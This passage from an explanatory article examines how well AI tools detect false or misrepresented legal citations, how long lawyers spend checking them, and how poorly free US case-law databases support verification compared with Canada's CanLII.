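Whether this matters depends on who runs the check. A lawyer reviewing a draft can look at 40 flagged passages and dismiss most of them. A law clerk screening hundreds of filings would spend most of the time on sound citations. A judge who acted on a flag without checking it could wrongly accuse someone.

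A lawyer can't assume that an unflagged citation is correct, either. In a brief with five false citations, the GPT-5 agent would miss about one and Claude Code about two. At these rates, a lawyer can use the software to decide which citations to read first, but still needs to read them all.

Claude Opus 4.8 is the newest model in this test, but several models have since scored higher on Legal Research Bench. A newer model could plausibly combine the GPT-5 agent's recall with Claude Code's precision, but it would still need access to page numbers.

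### Checking a claim with the opinion supplied

Much of the difficulty of checking a citation comes from finding the right text. *When Citations Mislead* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) removed that step by giving seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and one short claim about it, like the explanations lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. Each model had to say whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

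The PARCEL benchmark has 3,396 claims about court decisions from 2024 and 2025. A quarter of the claims are accurate. Half contradict the decision, for example by reversing the outcome, changing a condition or crediting the majority's view to a dissenting judge. The remaining quarter add something plausible that the decision doesn't contain, such as a precedent the court never cited.

The best models reached 97% accuracy. Models were worse at detecting missing support than at detecting a contradiction, and they did worst on invented precedents. This weakness is worrying in a citation checker because a brief that overstates a case often adds something the court never discussed.

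The 97% is hard to compare with the GPT-5 agent's 83.2% recall on misrepresented holdings, because the models, claims and scores all differ. A language model also wrote PARCEL's claims from a fixed list of alterations, so the errors in them may be easier to spot than those in real briefs. Still, the result suggests that current models can do much of the reading once they have the right opinion. Better access to opinions might therefore improve automated checking as much as a better model would.

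### Does checking cancel the time saved?

The usual argument is that an AI tool can save time even if a lawyer has to open and read every case it cites, because checking a named case is much easier than finding it. A checker starts with the case's name and number, while a researcher may have to look through dozens of decisions to find the one that controls.

The reply is right about the search but doesn't account for the time spent reading cases. A lawyer who finds a case the traditional way reads it to decide whether to use it, and so has already done most of the checking. With an AI draft, the lawyer still has to read the case afterward. AI therefore saves the most work when a case is hard to find but quick to read, and the least when the lawyer would have known where to look anyway.

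Checking time also grows with the number of citations. If each check takes five minutes, checking a brief with 20 citations takes 100 minutes, and checking one with 200 takes almost 17 hours. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. False citations probably take the longest to check, because a lawyer can confirm a real case with one successful search but may try several databases before deciding that a case doesn't exist.

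There is little direct evidence on whether AI saves more time than checking its citations takes. In the student trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, AI users finished most assignments faster, even counting whatever checking they did, but many of those assignments needed few citations. The higher scores for checking citations in the test by Chen and colleagues don't answer the question either, because that test measured models rather than people.

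Checking citations also can't reveal an omission. If an agent misses the controlling case, every citation in its answer may still pass all five steps. To find the missing case, the lawyer has to repeat some of the search the agent was supposed to do.

When a filer uses AI to save time but doesn't check the citations, that work passes to the opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. Liu and colleagues expect this burden to grow even if models make fewer errors, because easier drafting is likely to lead to more filings. A lawyer can therefore save time while the court system as a whole spends more time checking citations.

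### People without paid databases

People who represent themselves have the same duty to check as lawyers but often lack the tools. US court opinions are in the public domain, yet no free service has them all. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for one search, according to Liu and colleagues.

CourtListener is free, but it lacked about one in ten of the distinct citations in the briefs the researchers collected (2,854 of 27,949). Someone checking 20 genuine citations could therefore expect to find no record of two of them, and couldn't easily tell whether the database was incomplete or the AI had invented the cases. Some public law libraries offer free use of Westlaw or Lexis, but people have to know about it and be able to get there.

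Florida's new rule makes this gap more serious. A signer states "to the best of" their knowledge that the document has good grounds, but the clause on authorities has no such qualification. Someone who searched every free source and still cited a false case would apparently have broken the rule. But the Supreme Court of Florida requires notice and a hearing before any sanction, so a judge can take the person's efforts into account.

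Checking a citation is simpler in Canada, where CanLII, a nonprofit service of the country's law societies, provides free judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. According to Liu and colleagues, an Ontario tribunal wrote in 2025 that a person can verify whether a case exists with "a simple search on CanLII". They argue that a US court could not reasonably assume this. They recommend free public access to all US case law, along with court guidance that teaches people without lawyers how to verify AI answers.

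Canadian and English courts also avoid much of the pincite problem by numbering the paragraphs of their judgments. A lawyer can cite "paragraph 37", and anyone with a free copy can find it. In the US, lawyers often cite page numbers from a commercial publisher's edition. If US courts numbered the paragraphs of every opinion and lawyers cited those numbers, people and software could check new pincites for free. Pincites to older opinions would still need the printed page numbers.

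Free databases make it possible to check citations, but someone still has to search them. The barrister in *Ayinde* could have searched the National Archives' database at no cost.
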